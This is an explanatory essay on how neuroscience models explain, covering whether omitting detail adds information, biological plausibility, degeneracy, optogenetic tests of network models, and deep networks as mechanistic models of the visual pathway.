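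### When leaving out a detail adds information

In *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, Bradley agrees with mechanists that information is always good, but denies that leaving out a detail always gives less information. On this account, an explanation has a basis, which states the circumstances, and a link, which is a conditional that connects those circumstances to what happened.

Suppose Bob coughs during a concert, which annoys the conductor, and anyone else's cough would have annoyed the conductor too. "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" implies "if Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", but not the other way round, so the link is more informative without Bob. Naming Bob makes the basis more informative, however, because "Bob coughed" implies "someone coughed". The most informative explanation therefore mentions Bob in the basis and leaves him out of the link.

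The distinction between an explanation's link and its basis clears up much of the argument about precision and generality. Suppose eyes exaggerate edges whenever some parameter is between 1 and 10, and in one particular eye it is 5. The link "if the parameter is between 1 and 10, the eye exaggerates edges" is more informative than the same claim about 4 to 6. But the basis "the parameter is 5" is more informative than "the parameter is between 1 and 10". An explanation can therefore have a wide range in the link and an exact value in the basis. Woodward's account already combines a generalisation that covers many cases with the actual value of the cause in the particular case. Matthewson and Weisberg's result still holds for each statement separately, but the explanation as a whole can be both precise and general.

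Bradley also distinguishes giving more information from describing smaller things. Suppose someone heats water in a sealed glass until the glass cracks. "The water was boiling" seems a better explanation than "molecule A hit the glass with a momentum greater than z". The claim about molecule A describes something smaller, but it isn't more informative. It leaves out all the other molecules, and A could have been moving unusually fast by chance, so neither claim implies the other. The example therefore doesn't show that less information can make a better explanation. Similarly, a recording from one neuron is at a lower level than a description of a whole population, but it doesn't give more information about that population.

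A stronger link is also more likely to be false. To illustrate leaving out detail, Bradley moves from cyanide to the wider cyano group, which gives the link "substances in the cyano group cause death". But people take cyanocobalamin, the most common form of vitamin B12 in supplements, every day, and it contains a cyano group. Leaving out a detail adds information only if the broader claim is still true, and checking that requires evidence about the other cases. Levins wanted to solve this problem with his several models.

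Describing a cause at a higher level can weaken its explanatory link to the effect, even when the link stays true. If "poison" just means something that harms organisms, "poisons cause harm" is true by definition. Molière mocked doctors who said that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue", and Bradley thinks functional explanations in general have this fault. Siegel and Craver's similar example from neuroscience is the claim that the hippocampus encodes memories because it has the function by which memories are encoded. The criticism is fair when an explanation merely names a capacity, but it is much less convincing against functional analysis in Cummins's sense, since evidence about real children could refute his analysis of division.

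The most doubtful part of the view is Bradley's claim that every true detail in the basis improves an explanation, including those of fundamental physics. Bradley holds that extra details only seem to make an explanation worse because people have limited time and attention. Suppose Socrates held the cup of hemlock in his left hand. Bradley accepts that adding this improves the explanation of his death, and defends the claim by imagining someone who believes that a god called Dexter saves anyone who drinks hemlock with the right hand. This person knows that Socrates was right-handed and can't understand why he died. Learning which hand he used would resolve their confusion.

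But it would do so only by fitting in with a false belief. The person would now think Socrates died because he used the wrong hand, which is a worse explanation than everybody else's. Craver and Kaplan's standard gives a better result here because it leaves out the hand, since Socrates would have died whichever hand he used.

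## Biological plausibility in models of the brain

An explanation should include the relevant details, but someone building a model of the brain has to guess in advance which ones those are. Many neuroscientists are guided by biological plausibility, the degree to which a model's parts and operations agree with what biologists know of real nervous systems. Pulvermüller, Tomasello and colleagues (2021), in *Biological constraints on neural network models of cognitive function*, hold that network models need to be neurobiologically realistic to improve our understanding of complex brain functions. But a model can agree with a brain in several ways:

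- Its parts may resemble real ones. For example, its units may spike, or it may keep excitatory and inhibitory cells separate.
- It may learn through changes that real synapses could make.
- Its activity may rise and fall as recorded activity does.
- It may behave like the animal, mistakes included.

Agreement in one of these doesn't guarantee agreement in the others. For example, a pocket calculator gives the same answers to arithmetic problems as a careful schoolchild but has little else in common with the child.

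The parts of a model can match those of the brain to different degrees. *How to incorporate biological insights into network models and why it matters* (Bernáez Timón, Ekelmans and colleagues, 2022) orders models of the neuron by how much biological detail they include. In the simplest, a neuron is either silent or active. Slightly more detailed units turn their present input into a graded output, as units in most artificial networks do. Integrate-and-fire neurons also respond to recent input, and they give the time of each spike but not its shape. Modelling the shape requires ion channels, as in the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and the most detailed models also divide each cell into connected compartments. Each added level of detail brings more parameters and makes the model harder to analyse.

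### The objection to backpropagation

The best-known complaint about artificial networks as models of the brain concerns how they learn. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a connection of strength 1 to a middle unit, and then through a connection of strength 2 to the output. The output is 2. If it should have been 3, the first connection needs to get stronger. If the second connection instead has a strength of −2, the output is −2. If it should have been −1, the output is again too low by 1, but the first connection needs to get weaker. Whether the first connection should get stronger or weaker therefore depends on the sign of the second connection as well as on the error in the output.

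The first connection's input and the middle unit's activity are 1 in both cases, so nothing at that connection distinguishes them. Backpropagation gets the right answer by using the error at the output and the strength of the second connection. A real synapse seems to have access mainly to the activity of the two cells it joins and to nearby chemical signals. Bernáez Timón and colleagues write that it isn't clear how individual neurons and synapses would get information about the target or the state of the whole circuit.

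This is a good objection to the claim that brains use backpropagation exactly as computers do, but a weaker one to the claim that they approximate it. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz described a network that approximates backpropagation using only local changes at synapses, and researchers are now actively working on translating such global rules into local ones. Gradient descent can also turn an excitatory connection into an inhibitory one during training. This breaks Dale's law, which in these models means that all of a neuron's outgoing connections have the same sign. Researchers have since found training methods that follow the law without making networks worse at their tasks.

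The objection is serious if the model is supposed to explain how an animal learns. It matters less if the model is supposed to explain what an adult's visual cortex does, because training then only needs to produce a network that works the way the cortex does, much as two identical cash registers work the same way whatever their histories. That match needs separate evidence, though, since a different learning rule might have led to a different solution.

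### Blue Brain and Spaun

Miłkowski compares two large simulations that show how differently researchers can understand realism. The Blue Brain Project, associated with the neuroscientist Henry Markram, aimed to "reverse engineer the mammalian brain" from its cells upwards. It began with a column of about 10,000 neurons from the part of a two-week-old rat's cortex that handles touch. The model drew on around 15,000 experiments and included more than 30 types of interneuron, which mostly inhibit other cells in the same region. Nobody had a map of the column's connections, so the modellers connected the cells at random, following a rule that one study estimated to be about 74% accurate.

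Spaun, which Chris Eliasmith's laboratory published in 2012, has 2.5 million spiking neurons, but they are much simpler and less varied than Blue Brain's. It takes in images of digits and writes its answers with a simulated arm. Without any change to the model, it performs eight tasks, including copying a digit in the original handwriting, remembering a list, and choosing between three options whose rewards change. In another of these tasks, it receives examples in which 0074 becomes 74 and 0024 becomes 24, and has to produce the corresponding answer for 0014.

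Spaun's main purpose was to show how one set of neural mechanisms could perform eight tasks and switch quickly between them. In the model, the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control the switching. Miłkowski puts Spaun's agreement with biological behaviour at around 90% on all eight tasks, but points out that no neural data were available to test its overall architecture directly.

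Blue Brain had no comparable task. It isn't clear that a cortical column has a function of its own. Miłkowski compares it to an arbitrary stretch of the gut, which an anatomist could mark out although it has no distinct function. He also found no published test of how far the whole model diverged from the experiments it was based on. He concludes that Blue Brain is better understood as an environment for building explanatory models than as a single explanatory model.

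A 2013 simulation using Blue Brain's framework did produce a result about the local field potential, the combined electrical signal that an electrode picks up among neurons. Researchers had traditionally assumed that this signal reflects currents at synapses and the passive return currents that balance them. In the simulation, active currents through the cells' membranes dominated the signal instead. The simulation also predicted that spikes heavily contaminate the signal at around 150 Hz, which agreed with other research. Researchers could not have used a model without detailed currents, such as Spaun, to get these results, though the simulation showed nothing about how a rat switches between tasks.

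Markram's group published another large simulation in 2015, and other groups have built detailed models of the mouse's visual cortex. According to Bernáez Timón and colleagues, researchers often need to tune the connections in such models further before the activity looks biological, which moves the connections away from their measured strengths. Tuning can therefore make a model's dynamics more plausible but its parts less so, a problem that better data alone might not solve.

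### Details that constrain and details that serve

Neither simulation provides a general way to tell which details matter, but Whittington and Dorrell (2026) suggest one in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* They separate details that *constrain* which algorithms a brain could use from details that *serve* whatever algorithm it does use. In a computer, the treatment of the silicon serves, because the chip needs it to work but can still run almost any program. Limited memory constrains, because it rules some programs out. They think having several similar ion channels mostly serves the brain's algorithm, by keeping neurons working as the temperature changes. They count the need for local learning as a constraint because it makes exact backpropagation implausible.

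Marr emphasised how the task shapes the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell consider how the hardware shapes it, and argue that surprisingly few hardware details have much effect. Their evidence is that many successful models contain only simple units and connections, including reinforcement learning models of dopamine neurons and ring-shaped networks that track which way an animal is facing. They also include the theory of the cerebellum that Marr helped to develop and later considered disappointing, so a model can succeed by their standard and still leave out what someone else wanted explained.

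A network's architecture also affects which algorithm it learns. When trained to remember arbitrary sequences, recurrent networks, whose units feed back to one another, store the items in separate slots, as the prefrontal cortex seems to. If the network also has an external memory, it instead learns to track its position, as the hippocampus and neighbouring areas do. The task is the same in both cases, so the difference in algorithm must come from the architecture.

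### Why a neuron might code for one thing

Two of the details Whittington and Dorrell consider most important are that firing rates can't be negative and that activity uses energy. Together, these constraints can lead each neuron to represent a single variable.

Suppose two neurons must carry two quantities, x and y, which vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. Each neuron could carry one quantity, or one could carry (x + y)/√2 and the other (x − y)/√2. Either way, anyone who can read both neurons can recover x and y. If activity could be negative, and each neuron's energy use were the average of its squared activity, both arrangements would use 2/3 in total.

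But a firing rate can't go below zero, so each neuron needs a baseline that keeps its lowest value at 0. An unmixed neuron needs a baseline of 1. A mixed one needs √2, or about 1.41, because x and y are sometimes both −1. The mean squared firing rates then sum to 2.67 for the unmixed pair and 4.67 for the mixed pair, so the total is lower when each neuron has its own variable.

This result depends on which combinations of x and y occur. If the sizes of x and y never add up to more than 1, and all combinations within that limit are equally common, the unmixed neurons still need a baseline of 1 but the mixed ones need only about 0.71. Mixing then has a lower penalty than keeping the variables apart (1.33 versus 2.33). Whittington and Dorrell use this kind of argument to explain why grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves, sometimes shift their firing towards rewards.

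The argument gives researchers a reason to study single neurons. Without such constraints, infinitely many mixtures would carry the same information, and researchers could learn little about the algorithm from a neuron's responses. Mathematicians call this freedom a symmetry. A penalty on energy use also limits how large the activity can be, which breaks a symmetry of scale. A penalty on long connections makes each neuron's position matter, and artificial networks with such a penalty develop maps that resemble those in the visual cortex.

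### An algorithm that depends on the task

These constraints can also affect the algorithm itself. Whittington and Dorrell borrow an example from Jarvis and colleagues (2025), in which a network has to report whether x and y match. This is the tally network's task with the answers reversed and a third input, z, that indicates the answer.

| x | y | z | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Δ | 1 |
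| 1 | −1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −Δ | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | Δ | 1 |

One possible solution, the shortcut, ignores x and y and uses two hidden neurons, one active when z is positive and the other when z is negative. Another, the lookup, uses four hidden neurons, each of which responds to one row of the table.

Suppose that strong connections are penalized, and that the penalty is the sum of the squares of all the weights. In the shortcut, each neuron has an input weight of size α and an output weight of size β, so the penalty is 2(α² + β²). To give outputs of 1 and −1, the network needs αβΔ = 1. The penalty is smallest when α and β are equal, which makes it 4/Δ. The same reasoning gives the lookup a penalty of 8/√(2 + Δ²).

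When Δ is 0.5, the shortcut costs 8, because detecting such a small signal takes large weights, and the lookup costs about 5.3. When Δ is 1, the shortcut costs 4 and the lookup about 4.6. The lower-cost algorithm changes from the lookup to the shortcut at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. An experimenter could tell the two algorithms apart by recording from single neurons, since a shortcut neuron responds to two of the rows and a lookup neuron to only one.

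The example shows that a penalty on connections *can* determine which algorithm a network uses, but it is weaker evidence that the brain's energy budget does so. Jarvis and colleagues had already derived exactly the same switching point from how fast a network learns each solution, without appealing to energy. Engineers also routinely penalise large weights when they train artificial networks, so the penalty is not specific to biology.

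### Which details might not matter

When pressed, Whittington and Dorrell guess that the following play a lesser role in shaping the algorithm in most known cases:

- ion channels, spiking and dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives signals),
- plasticity rules and the molecular machinery behind them,
- glia, the brain's other main type of cell,
- the balance of excitation and inhibition, and oscillations.

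They think that cortical layers, local microcircuits and neurotransmitters affect how the brain implements its algorithms but not which ones it uses. They list some exceptions, such as neurons that compute with the timing of spikes. They also admit that their thesis is "a long way from substantiated", because testing it requires knowing both what the brain computes and how. Most of their evidence comes from the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex. In vision, researchers often don't know what the task is, let alone the algorithm.

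The line between constraining and serving is also less clear than the example of the computer suggests. Ion channels take time to open and close, which helps rule out algorithms that need very many steps in a row. They also affect how much energy a spike uses, and energy is one of the constraints that Whittington and Dorrell rely on most. Perhaps modellers can often replace a biological detail with a single number, such as a speed or the energy a spike uses, and leave out the machinery that produces it, which would still make models much simpler.

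### The case for realism

Bernáez Timón and colleagues argue that explaining how cells and synapses give rise to behaviour requires more realistic models. They want the same model to match measured connectivity, reproduce recorded activity, and perform the task. A network trained only on a task can perform it, but perhaps in a way no brain does. A detailed simulation of a circuit might match the connectivity and recordings but fail at the task.

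One of their examples is the "paradoxical response" in the cortex. When experimenters stimulate a certain class of inhibitory neurons, the activity of those neurons goes down. A model with separate excitatory and inhibitory populations can explain this. Call their activities E and I, and suppose they settle where

E = 10 + aE − bI

I = d + 2E − I

Here d is the outside drive to the inhibitory cells, a is how strongly the excitatory cells excite one another, and b is how strongly the inhibitory cells inhibit the excitatory cells. In a "strong-loop" circuit, a and b are both 2, while in a "weak-loop" circuit, a is 0.875 and b is 1.

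| Drive to inhibitory cells (d) | Strong-loop circuit | Weak-loop circuit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | E = 8, I = 9 | E = 8, I = 9 |
| 4 | E = 6, I = 8 | E ≈ 7.1, I ≈ 9.1 |

In the strong-loop circuit, the excitatory cells excite one another so much that their activity would grow uncontrollably without inhibition. Stimulating the inhibitory cells makes the excitatory cells less active, and the inhibitory cells then lose more input than the stimulation added, so their own activity falls. In the weak-loop circuit, they lose less input than the stimulation added, so their activity rises. A model with a single population of interchangeable units has no separate inhibitory cells to stimulate, so it can't represent this experiment.

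Modelling has also revealed how individual neurons behave. Many cells in the visual cortex keep the same orientation preference whether contrast is high or low. Theorists showed that the usual model of a neuron, in which output rises linearly above a threshold, could not explain this, and that only a power law could. Experiments later confirmed the power law.

Whittington and Dorrell's claim is about algorithms, so these examples don't refute it. Two circuits might run the same algorithm and still respond differently to stimulation. But a neuroscientist who wants to predict the effect of a drug or an electrode can't ignore the balance of excitation and inhibition merely because it doesn't shape the algorithm.

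### Different parameters, similar activity

With a drive of 2, the strong-loop and weak-loop circuits are equally active, so you couldn't tell them apart by recording their average activity. Real circuits may differ in the same way. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied the pyloric rhythm, which a small group of neurons in crabs and lobsters produces to move part of the foregut. They simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this network, with different combinations of synaptic strengths and cell properties. Very different combinations produced virtually indistinguishable activity, a phenomenon biologists call degeneracy.

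Because of degeneracy, many out of millions of candidate models can produce the right rhythm, so producing it is weak evidence that a particular model has the right parameters. There may also be no single right set of parameters for the species, since healthy animals may differ considerably from one another.

Parameters can still matter. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study of a modified version of the same model, generated 100 versions with different parameters but similar outputs, then changed those parameters. The rhythm survived changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own channels, so the exact strength of a synapse may matter less to this rhythm than the properties of the cells it connects.

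Degenerate circuits can also share a relationship among their connection strengths that is hard to see in any single measurement. Bernáez Timón and colleagues describe studies of the mouse's visual cortex in which estimates of strength for the same type of connection differed by as much as a factor of ten. Several sets of strengths could reproduce the same recordings, but the strengths in each set were related in the same systematic way, as were the values measured in the separate studies. The two circuits above are a simple example, since any a and b for which 9b − 8a = 2 allow activities of 8 and 9 when the drive is 2. An explanation of that activity can therefore state the relationship without the individual strengths, but predicting the effects of stimulation requires more information.

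### Testing plausibility by intervention

In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues based a test on this point. In optogenetics, experimenters make chosen types of neuron sensitive to light and then switch them on with a flash. Sourmpis and colleagues fitted artificial networks to recordings of undisturbed activity and tested whether the networks could predict the effects of a flash without being trained on trials that included one.

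They first tried this on two simulated circuits whose wiring they knew. Each circuit had two areas, A and B, with 250 spiking neurons per area. Signals went only from A to B in one circuit and in both directions in the other. The circuits behaved almost identically when undisturbed. The team then fitted a generic network, in which any unit could excite or inhibit any other, and a "biologically informed" network. The biologically informed network had spiking units, obeyed Dale's law, kept inhibition within each area, and favoured sparse connections between areas.

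The generic network fitted undisturbed activity slightly better than the biologically informed network did. But when the team activated or silenced area B, the generic network's predictions of how often area A would respond were wrong by 48.5 percentage points on average, compared with 7 for the biologically informed network.

The results for real mice were similar but weaker. The mice had learned to lick for water after a touch on a whisker. The model contained 1,500 neurons from six areas of the cortex, each matched to a recorded cell. The generic network again fitted the undisturbed recordings better. When the experimenters silenced an area, the generic network's predictions of the change in licking were off by 21 percentage points, and the biologically informed network's were off by 16. That improvement is statistically significant, but 16 points is still a large error, and the model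 underestimated the effects of silencing three of the six areas.

The team removed one biological feature at a time and found that Dale's law and local inhibition produced most of the improvement. Sparse connections and spiking both made little difference, and the result for spiking fits Whittington and Dorrell's guess. Dale's law and local inhibition probably mattered because the light acted on particular cell types. A network with an inhibitory cell that also excites its neighbours will get even the first effect of the flash wrong. Sourmpis and colleagues suggest that spiking might matter more for interventions that depend on precise timing. If so, there is no one list of details that every plausible model needs, because the necessary details depend on which interventions the model should predict.

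### What a wiring diagram adds

Measuring the connections directly might remove much of this uncertainty, but not all of it. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons, which biologists trace in thin slices of tissue under an electron microscope. Even a complete map would leave gaps. The strong-loop and weak-loop circuits, for example, have the same wiring diagram, with the same cells exciting and inhibiting one another, and differ only in the strength of two connections. *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, a study of the macaque's visual areas, notes that realistic models of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available data on connectivity. The study therefore used knowledge of physiologically realistic activity to refine the connections.

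Work on the fruit fly is more encouraging. World Wide's *Network Models*, a summary of research talks, describes how Srinivas Turaga's team simulated the fly's visual pathway with 64 types of cell. They took the pattern of connections from electron microscopy and added simple parameters for how the cells respond over time. The model reproduced the known selectivity of certain cells for motion and made new, testable predictions. Sourmpis and colleagues also cite research in which details of cell types and wiring improved models of the fly's vision.

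The fly results suggest that wiring can greatly narrow down a circuit's function when modellers combine it with the right additional information. They don't show that wiring alone determines function, since the team still had to supply the dynamics. In the two-population example, the missing information is easy to get. Recording both populations once more with a drive of 4 would show which circuit is which, because inhibitory activity falls to 8 in one and rises to about 9.1 in the other.

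## Artificial networks as models of the brain

The simulation of the fly's visual pathway began with a wiring diagram, but many researchers begin with a task. They train an artificial network to recognise objects, for example, without using any brain recordings. If the network's activity still matches activity in an animal's brain, they may claim that the network explains part of the brain, even though its units have no ion channels and it learned by backpropagation.

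### Scoring a network against a brain

Researchers show the same pictures to the network and to a monkey, and record how strongly each unit and each neuron responds. There is rarely one unit that behaves just like a given neuron, so they usually predict the neuron from a weighted sum of many units in one layer:

predicted response to picture x = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + a_M u_M(x)

Here u₁(x) is the first unit's activation, and the weights a₁, a₂ and so on are the same for every picture. Researchers choose the weights that fit best on some of the pictures and then test them on the rest, so a mapping can't score well just by fitting the pictures used to choose its weights.

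Suppose there are two units and the best weights are 3 and 1. If a new picture gives the units activations of 1 and 3, the predicted response is 6. Suppose the predictions for four new pictures are 3, 6, 4 and 7, and the neuron's actual responses are 2, 4, 6 and 8. The squared errors add up to 10. Always guessing the neuron's average response of 5 would make them add up to 20, so the mapping explains half of the variance. The correlation between predictions and responses is about 0.71, the square root of a half.

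The best-known early result came in 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared a deep convolutional network with the ventral visual pathway, which primates use to recognise objects. The pathway runs from V1 through V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, much as each area in the pathway treats different parts of the visual field alike. Cao and Yamins (2021) report in the first part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the network's top layers explained about 50% of the variance in IT. An intermediate layer was the best match for V4, and later studies matched the lowest layers to V1. The network had only learned to categorise objects, yet it predicted IT better than a model that was given the correct category, so activity in IT reflects more than the object's category.

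Monkeys' brains differ, so it would be unfair to expect a network to match one monkey better than another monkey does. Cao and Yamins cite an unpublished estimate that the correlation between two animals is about 0.8 after the same kind of mapping, and they use it to raise the network's score to about 87%. That correction may be generous, because dividing 0.7 by 0.8 gives a correlation of 0.875, which corresponds to only about 77% of the variance. Cao and Yamins accept that the remaining gap matters and that closing it will probably require changes to the model, such as adding feedback connections.

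A good score for each brain area may not be enough either. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) argues that patterns of alignment across several brain regions show the limits of normative models, those based on what a system should achieve.

### When a network counts as a mechanistic model

A mechanist will want more than a good score. The 3M requirement asks for a match with the mechanism's parts and causes, and it isn't obvious what a network's units correspond to. Cao and Yamins answer with a revised requirement, which they call 3M++. It keeps the demand for a mapping but adds two conditions:

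- The model must be runnable. Given new inputs of the kind the real system receives, it has to produce the behaviour that the researchers want to explain.
- The mapping between the model and an animal's brain must be of the same kind as the mapping needed between two animals of the same species.

The first condition sets a minimum level of detail. A diagram with one box for each brain area fails because it can't take in a picture and identify what is in it, and a model with a single unit for each area fails for the same reason. The detail needed depends on the behaviour. A model that only has to match a monkey's average accuracy can be coarser than one that has to make the same mistakes as the monkey on the same pictures.

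The second condition depends on how brains differ between animals. It may be possible to match each neuron in one animal's retina to a neuron in another's. This almost certainly fails in IT, because the neurons there depend heavily on experience. Researchers therefore often use weighted sums to compare IT in two monkeys, and under the second condition they may compare a network with a monkey in the same way. Critics complain that fitting weights is mere curve-fitting, but Cao and Yamins reply that it is no more so than when researchers compare two animals.

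A weighted sum of one network's units can't always match the responses of a unit in another. Suppose the A − B unit of the difference network were a neuron, and someone tried to predict its responses from the tally and overlap units of the tally network. The neuron responds with 1 when only A is on and 0 when only B is on. But the tally is 1 and the overlap is 0 in both cases, so any weighted sum gives the same prediction for both. Across the four inputs, the best weights explain only a third of the variance, so this test can distinguish the two networks even though their outputs are identical.

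Some biological evidence also supports using weighted sums. Measured this way, the same area in two monkeys is much more alike than V4 and IT are in one monkey. But Cao and Yamins concede that nobody yet knew whether weighted sums were exactly the right kind of mapping, and they give a reason to think them too loose. IT has patches where many neurons respond to faces. A weighted sum can give a few face units large weights, so a network with too few of them could still match IT.

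3M++ lets a model of rapid object recognition leave out a great deal:

- the timing of individual spikes,
- the division of neurons into excitatory and inhibitory cells,
- ion channels, and the effects of drugs, temperature and oxygen,
- the way the brain learned to do the task.

It requires the model to include the many units within each area and the order of the areas. In theory, one enormous layer could approximate any function that a deep network computes, but matching that layer to a series of brain areas would take a very different kind of mapping from the one that matches one monkey's brain to another's.

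A model can also predict very well and still fail as an explanation. Researchers trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the input-output behavior of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and it predicted new data well. But the neuron doesn't contain seven subsystems connected in a row, and the network's units don't represent molecules or any other part of the cell. If one described both coarsely enough to make them match, neither description would have enough detail to run as a simulation.

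*Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) presents 3M++ as a response to the worry that the original requirement is too restrictive. Yet Kaplan already reads the original leniently, and Cao and Yamins think their own constraints are probably stronger than the original ones. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* points out that defenders of these networks can also treat them as partial explanations and accept that we needn't understand every detail of them.

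The case for calling the 2014 network mechanistic is good but incomplete. The network has roughly as many layers as the pathway has areas, and the layers match the areas in the right order. However, the scores measure how well patterns of activity match, whereas 3M also requires the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations. Matching activity is evidence of that correspondence but doesn't test it directly.

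### Understanding a network through its task

The formula for a Gabor function lets us predict roughly how a cell will respond to tilted stripes. Nobody has found such a short formula for V4 or IT, and there may not be one, because optimisation tends to produce complicated systems. Cao and Yamins (2021) argue in the second part of *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that we can also make a network intelligible by showing that its task and architecture allowed few other solutions.

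Cao and Yamins's first example is a single-layer network that Bruno Olshausen and David Field optimised to transmit pictures accurately with as little activity as possible. It developed filters that resemble Gabor functions, although nobody had built these in. Networks trained to recognise objects have a harder task and more layers, and one of their early layers predicts V1 better than either the Gabor formula or Olshausen and Field's network. Cao and Yamins conclude that V1 is best understood as the first stage of a system whose later stages have to recognise objects.

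This relies on what they call the contravariance principle: the stronger the constraints on a system, the less the possible solutions vary. If a task is hard enough, any network that does it well is likely to resemble any other, including a brain. The tally and difference networks show how this could work. Both can do the easy task of reporting whether exactly one input is on. If the task also requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 0.5, only the tally network can do it.

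But the principle isn't logically necessary, because although a new requirement can only remove solutions, those that remain needn't be alike. If ten designs are arranged from least to most brain-like and a requirement rules out the middle eight, the remaining two are as different as any pair in the original ten. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes a narrower claim, linking strong alignment to *minimal* solutions to hard tasks. Architecture also matters, as Whittington and Dorrell's examples showed.

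Cao and Yamins treat the strength of the constraints as an empirical question, and think the results from vision answer it. Researchers also tried to predict the recordings with untrained networks, shallower networks, layers corresponding to the wrong brain area, and neurons from other areas. All of these did worse than the right layer of a trained network. Cao and Yamins argue that the network's success would be a kind of miracle if the task and architecture had nothing to do with how the brain works. They compare this success to the X-ray photographs of DNA, whose pattern of spots would have been very unlikely if the molecule's structure had been quite different from Watson and Crick's model.

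This is good evidence that the trained networks share something with the visual pathway that the others lack, but much weaker evidence about what that is. The argument also assumes that natural selection shaped the pathway for a task like the network's. Cao and Yamins accept that this may be false in other cases. If evolution could have reached several quite different solutions and happened to reach one, there is no reason to expect a trained network to find the same one.

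### Does better prediction cost understanding?

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction Versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, is more pessimistic, but mostly about a different use of networks. She examines networks that researchers fit directly to neural data because a large enough network can approximate almost any function. These researchers don't intend the units to stand for neurons. She says her argument applies to only some aspects of the work on networks trained to recognise objects.

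One of her cases is decoding the motor cortex, which means using its activity to work out how someone intends to move. A simple method from the 1980s gives each neuron a preferred direction and adds up the directions, weighted by firing rate. If the neuron for "down" fires at 40 spikes per second and the neuron for "left" at 10, the predicted movement is downwards and about 14 degrees to the left. The method relies on the false assumption that preferred directions are spread evenly, but anyone can work out what it will predict. Recurrent networks now decode movements better, but their users can't tell in advance how a change in firing will change the prediction.

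Simple models of the retina, which add up the light in different parts of a cell's receptive field, work well for dots and bars but badly for natural scenes. In 2016, researchers trained a convolutional network on the responses of retinal ganglion cells to 25 minutes of film. Even when they trained it only on films of random flicker, it predicted the responses to natural scenes fairly well, which the earlier models had failed to do. But it was hard to tell from the network's weights what function it had learned.

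Chirimuuta takes her standard of intelligibility from the philosopher Henk de Regt: scientists should be able to recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without doing exact calculations. Her argument is roughly this:

1. Real neurons compute complicated, non-linear functions, so an accurate model has to approximate these closely.
2. The older models were intelligible because they were mostly linear, made explicit assumptions about what neurons encode, suggested a circuit one could draw, and stated the function they computed.
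3. A network that approximates a very complicated function lacks these features.
4. So a model of what neurons compute can be very intelligible or very accurate, but not both.
5. A model that isn't intelligible gives scientists little understanding of the neurons.
6. So progress in prediction will not bring progress in understanding.

She doesn't think better tools for looking inside networks would remove the trade-off. Even if someone wrote out the function a network had learned, it would be non-linear and have far more terms than the older models, so nobody could read off what it implied. She concludes that the most accurate models don't always provide understanding, and that simplified and partly false ones can. She also rejects a proposal by some neuroscientists to define understanding as the ability to predict and control the brain.

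In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Crook and Kästner grant that individual models may face a trade-off between accuracy and ease of understanding, but they dispute the fifth step. They argue that scientists want to understand the brain, not the model, and that a model that is hard to understand may still teach them more about the brain than an easy one.

Crook and Kästner imagine a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob uses a model with two predictors, which he can add up perfectly in his head. Alice's model has five predictors with different weights. She forgets one of them and sometimes mixes up the weights, but her predictions are still better than Bob's. Crook and Kästner say that Alice understands the behaviour better than Bob does, although she understands her model less well than he understands his.

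The example shows that someone can have one kind of understanding without the other. It doesn't show that this happens with large networks, because Alice can estimate a sum of four terms in her head, and nobody can do that with a network that has millions of weights. The example also uses prediction as its main test of understanding, and Chirimuuta wants to keep the two separate.

The real cases are more persuasive. Researchers studied how an image classifier called InceptionV1 detects curves and found that more than 50,000 parameters carried out an algorithm they could describe in a few sentences and rebuild by hand. Another team recorded from neurons in macaque V4 and worked out which images would excite each one most. The neurons fell into groups that preferred, for example, eye-like shapes or grids, and they closely resembled single units in InceptionV1. The team suggested using the network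 to predict how V4 encodes colour boundaries and then testing the predictions in monkeys.

A network can also be useful when nobody knows exactly how it works. Kozachkov and colleagues trained recurrent networks to hold items in memory, and gave some of them synapses whose strength changes briefly with use. Both kinds coped with distractions, but the networks with changeable synapses lost less of their ability when connections were removed, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex. By comparing whole networks, the researchers could partly answer a what-if question about a mechanism.

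Studying a network can only reveal what it has learned, though. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, that researchers trained on simulated orbits. It could predict the planets' movements but had not learned the laws behind them, so even a perfect account of that network wouldn't have taught anyone those laws.

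Chirimuuta is probably right that the simple models she discusses are easier to think with than the networks that replaced them, and this may remain true. But the last step of her argument doesn't follow, because scientists can learn about the brain from a model they only partly understand, and they can keep using the simple models too.

### The objection from shape and texture

The arguments so far mostly assume that a network with a high score resembles the brain. In 2022, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They argued that good predictions don't show that a network and a brain work in the same way, and that modellers had paid too little attention to what psychologists know about human vision. Crook and Kästner report one of the mismatches. People recognise objects mainly by shape, whereas Robert Geirhos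 and colleagues found in 2018 that standard image networks rely mainly on texture.

A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant can test whether someone identifies objects by shape or by texture. Someone who goes by shape will call it a cat, and someone who goes by texture will call it an elephant. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always agree. If a neuron responds to cat-shaped outlines and a unit in a network responds to cat fur, the unit would therefore predict the neuron very well on new photographs, and the score would not reveal that they detect different things. Similarly, if input B were always off, the tally unit would predict the A − B unit perfectly.

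Testing on held-out pictures doesn't solve this problem when they come from the same kind of collection. The controls that Cao and Yamins rely on don't fully solve it either, because an untrained network could do worse than a trained one just by detecting neither fur nor outlines.

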